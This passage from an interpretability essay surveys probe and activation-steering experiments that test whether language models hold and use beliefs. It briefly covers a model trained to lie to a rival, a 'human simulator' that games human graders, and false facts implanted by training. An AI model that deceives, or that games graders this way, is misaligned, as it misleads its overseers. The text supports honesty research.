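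Uniformity is a practical requirement because if the direction for truth reversed from one subject to the next, we could not read a model's beliefs on a new subject, even though the model might still track the truth. Whether a representation looks uniform can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards, and they worked on both kinds only in the middle layers.

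The requirement that a system use a belief is causal, so it differs in kind from another rule about labels. A debate about reference shows why this difference matters. Hilary Putnam argued that fixing which sentences are true does not fix what their words refer to. Suppose we pair the bridge with the ferry, let "the bridge" refer to the ferry, and let "is closed" apply to anything whose partner is closed. "The bridge is closed" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and a similar reinterpretation works for every other sentence. One answer is that "bridge" refers to bridges because bridges cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence, whose word "cause" we could reinterpret too. David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that such a constraint requires the words and their referents to stand in the causal relation itself, not that a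 sentence about causes come out true. Similarly, whether changing a model's activations alters its choices is a fact about the model, and it stays the same however we reinterpret the model's sentences.

### Changing a belief and watching the choices

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate how a model might use a belief with an imagined experiment. A model reads that it is raining and must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. It chooses the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now chooses the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using its representation of that sentence's truth.

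The difficulty is that a belief affects behaviour only in combination with a goal. True beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, but the two will say opposite things. A thorough test therefore needs several goals:

1. Find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and check that it works on new subjects and wordings.
2. While the model processes one statement, shift its activations along that direction, from true to false or from false to true.
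3. Give the model several tasks in which the statement matters for different reasons, and compare its choices with and without the shift.
4. Repeat the comparison with shifts of the same size in unrelated directions.

Suppose the bridge is closed, and the ferry runs only while the bridge is closed. Alice left town before the closure and thinks the bridge is open. A model represents all this correctly. One direction in its activations encodes the facts about the bridge, and another encodes what Alice thinks about it.

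| Task | No shift | Facts shifted to "open" | Alice's view shifted to "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how Alice will cross | Bridge | Bridge | Ferry |
| Choose a route for a delivery | Ferry | Bridge | Ferry |
| Send a stranger the wrong way | Bridge | Ferry | Bridge |

In the first task, only the direction for Alice's view affects the answer. A researcher who ran no other task might conclude that the model itself believes the bridge is open, when it actually believes only that Alice thinks so. The delivery task distinguishes these two beliefs, because the parcel's arrival depends on whether the bridge is open and not on anyone's opinion of it. The third task rules out a simpler explanation, that the shift merely made the word "bridge" more likely. Such a shift would push both the delivery and the stranger towards the bridge, whereas a changed belief moves them in opposite directions.

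If a human grades the delivery plan without checking whether the parcel arrived, the grader's opinion affects success too. A model trained on such grades might choose its plans by predicting that opinion. The human simulator can therefore pass a test of use on any set of tasks that people grade by their own judgement.

Researchers also need cases that separate the candidates when they train a probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and to tell a rival the other number. With an ally, the true number is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. On conversations with a rival, this probe ranked the true numbers almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The true number could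 still be read from the model while it lied, but the prompt had stated that number, and Jayabahu did not test whether the model used it.

Some experiments have changed what a model predicts about a character. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports shifting Mistral-7B's activations along a direction for false claims that a character believes. The shift raised accuracy on questions about characters' false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while a random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy on questions about what those characters would do rose only from 30% to 41%.

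The two viewpoints may also share part of their mechanism. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one set of directions held a colour, while another set, active at the question, selected between Anna's belief and reality. Changing the stored colour affected answers about reality and answers about Anna roughly equally. So if a shift changes both the prediction about Alice and the delivery route, it may have altered a shared store, and we should not conclude that the model confuses Alice's beliefs with its own. Steele and colleagues did not test predictions of anyone's actions.

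### Shifts along truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) report an early intervention test on two LLaMA-2 models. They trained probes on statements about which countries cities are in, then tested the probes' directions on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt contained two labelled examples and a new statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. At the end of the new statement, before the model answered, they shifted its activations along a probe's direction by the amount that would give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one, or the reverse.

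For a false statement, they measured the effect as

effect = (S − F) / (T − F).

Each letter is an average of the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE": T for true statements, F for false ones, and S for false ones after the shift. If T is 0.6, F is −0.4 and S is 0.45, the effect is 0.85, so the shift has covered 85% of the gap. These are the results for the model with 13 billion parameters:

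| How they found the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average true and false statement | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Standard linear probe trained with labels | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Difference between the average likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first three probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, but the first probe's direction had more than twice the effect of the other two in making the model treat false statements as true. Accuracy alone therefore does not show how much a model relies on a direction.

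The last row is a reason for caution, because Marks and Tegmark took that direction from nonfactual text that differed only in how probable its final word was. It worked well, perhaps because true Spanish translations are also much more probable than false ones. This relationship reverses for negated translations, so repeating the intervention on them would help separate truth from plausibility. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

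*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that shifts along directions found by the same averaging method reversed the labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen models. But a model could use one representation to label statements and another to make decisions.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that the direction that separates true from false most uniformly need not be the one a model uses most. They identified one direction that worked across many subjects and kinds of dishonesty, and others that worked in only one area. They shifted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer to 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect probability by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by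 0.07. With natural logarithms, the ratio rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%, which rarely changes an answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, so it may be unsuited to a test of factual knowledge.

### Effects on reasoning and decisions

Other experiments change a model's activations while it reasons. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as one stating that the capital of France is New York and then asking for the capital. They found activations that encoded the answer a model had not chosen, and added them repeatedly as it reasoned. In Gemma-3-27B, strengthening the false answer moved the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 85.4% of cases, and strengthening the true answer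 did so in 66.7%. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 75.5% and 83.3% respectively. Chance would give 50%, and adding noise or unrelated representations had no similar effect.

Success here meant changing the scores, even if the answer stayed the same, though some answers did change. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also count any representation that guides a response as a belief, whether or not the model takes it to be true. Strengthening "New York" might only make the model more likely to produce those words. A stricter test would use a question whose answer doesn't name a city, such as whether someone travelling from London to the French capital must cross the Atlantic. A model that had changed its belief would switch its answer from no to yes.

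*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested a model's decision whether to answer, instead of a factual answer. As expected, the model declined to answer less often when researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton raised its internal signals of confidence, and more often when they lowered them.

Without any intervention, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* provides a useful way to vary the goal. It covers screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. In each setting, the researchers posed the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as costs for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. Suppose a bet gains 4 points if a player is the werewolf and loses 1 otherwise. If p is the probability that the player is the werewolf, the bet is worth taking when

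4p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 20%.

A model should make the same choice whether the prompt sets a threshold of 20% or penalizes missing the werewolf four times as heavily as a false accusation. For the most capable models, a single inferred probability accurately predicted choices even in a framing and a setting the researchers had not used to fit the prediction. Weaker models often applied a higher probability threshold when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

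These experiments show that one belief-like quantity can explain many choices, but they don't show which activations carry it. Shifting activations during the experiments would help identify them. If a shift raised the model's probability for the event from 15% to 30%, the model should start accepting the bet above and become less willing to bet against the event. A shift that merely favoured the word "yes" would make it more willing to accept both bets.

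### When the output changes but the belief may not

An intervention can change an answer by acting directly on the output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) discusses this problem for representations that determine the next token's probabilities. Editing such a representation also changes the model's next-token prediction, and that change alone might produce the effect. The researchers therefore also tried shifts that left the prediction unchanged, and these still had a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

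Even if changing a model's activations has a large immediate effect, the effect may not last. In an exploratory experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping activations often changed which answer a model mentioned next in its reasoning. But its eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

A strong shift can also disrupt the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested shifts along a direction for correctness at six strengths, three each way. In one set of 30 questions, only 10 answers changed, and one of those changed at every strength in both directions, which is not how a belief should respond. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) likewise found that shifts in unrelated directions appreciably affected answers, though less than shifts along the probe's direction.

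A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction for success, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded on new questions. The model might not use the information, or the researchers might have shifted something that only accompanies it.

### Beliefs that depend on the setting

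A direction that passes the test in one setting may represent something else in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B. They included conversations in which the model had to give opposite answers, so that the probes would not just follow the expected reply. When they replayed a scripted conversation in which the model makes spiritual claims about chakras, the probes still worked on basic science but ranked false answers about chakras above true ones. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the side the model was playing.

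Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows. A test of use within the conversation might still attribute the role's claims to the model, since those claims guide its answers. To decide between these interpretations, researchers could give the model a practical task in the same conversation and see which claims it relies on. Interventions would also need care, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same shift could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation.

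A belief may be false even when we correctly identify it from how the model uses it. If a model's training text predates the bridge's closure, the model may route every delivery over the bridge, and the direction that guides its plans will classify "the bridge is open" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein hope to find such errors by first establishing a method on facts the model knows and then applying it elsewhere. The method would show that the model believes the bridge is open, but someone would still have to check the bridge to find out that the belief is false.

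A model's activations may barely show an error. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in models through prompts or further training, and standard truth probes scored many of these facts more like known truths than known falsehoods. Probes designed to expose the implanted facts could still tell most of them from true statements, but the researchers knew which facts they had made up.
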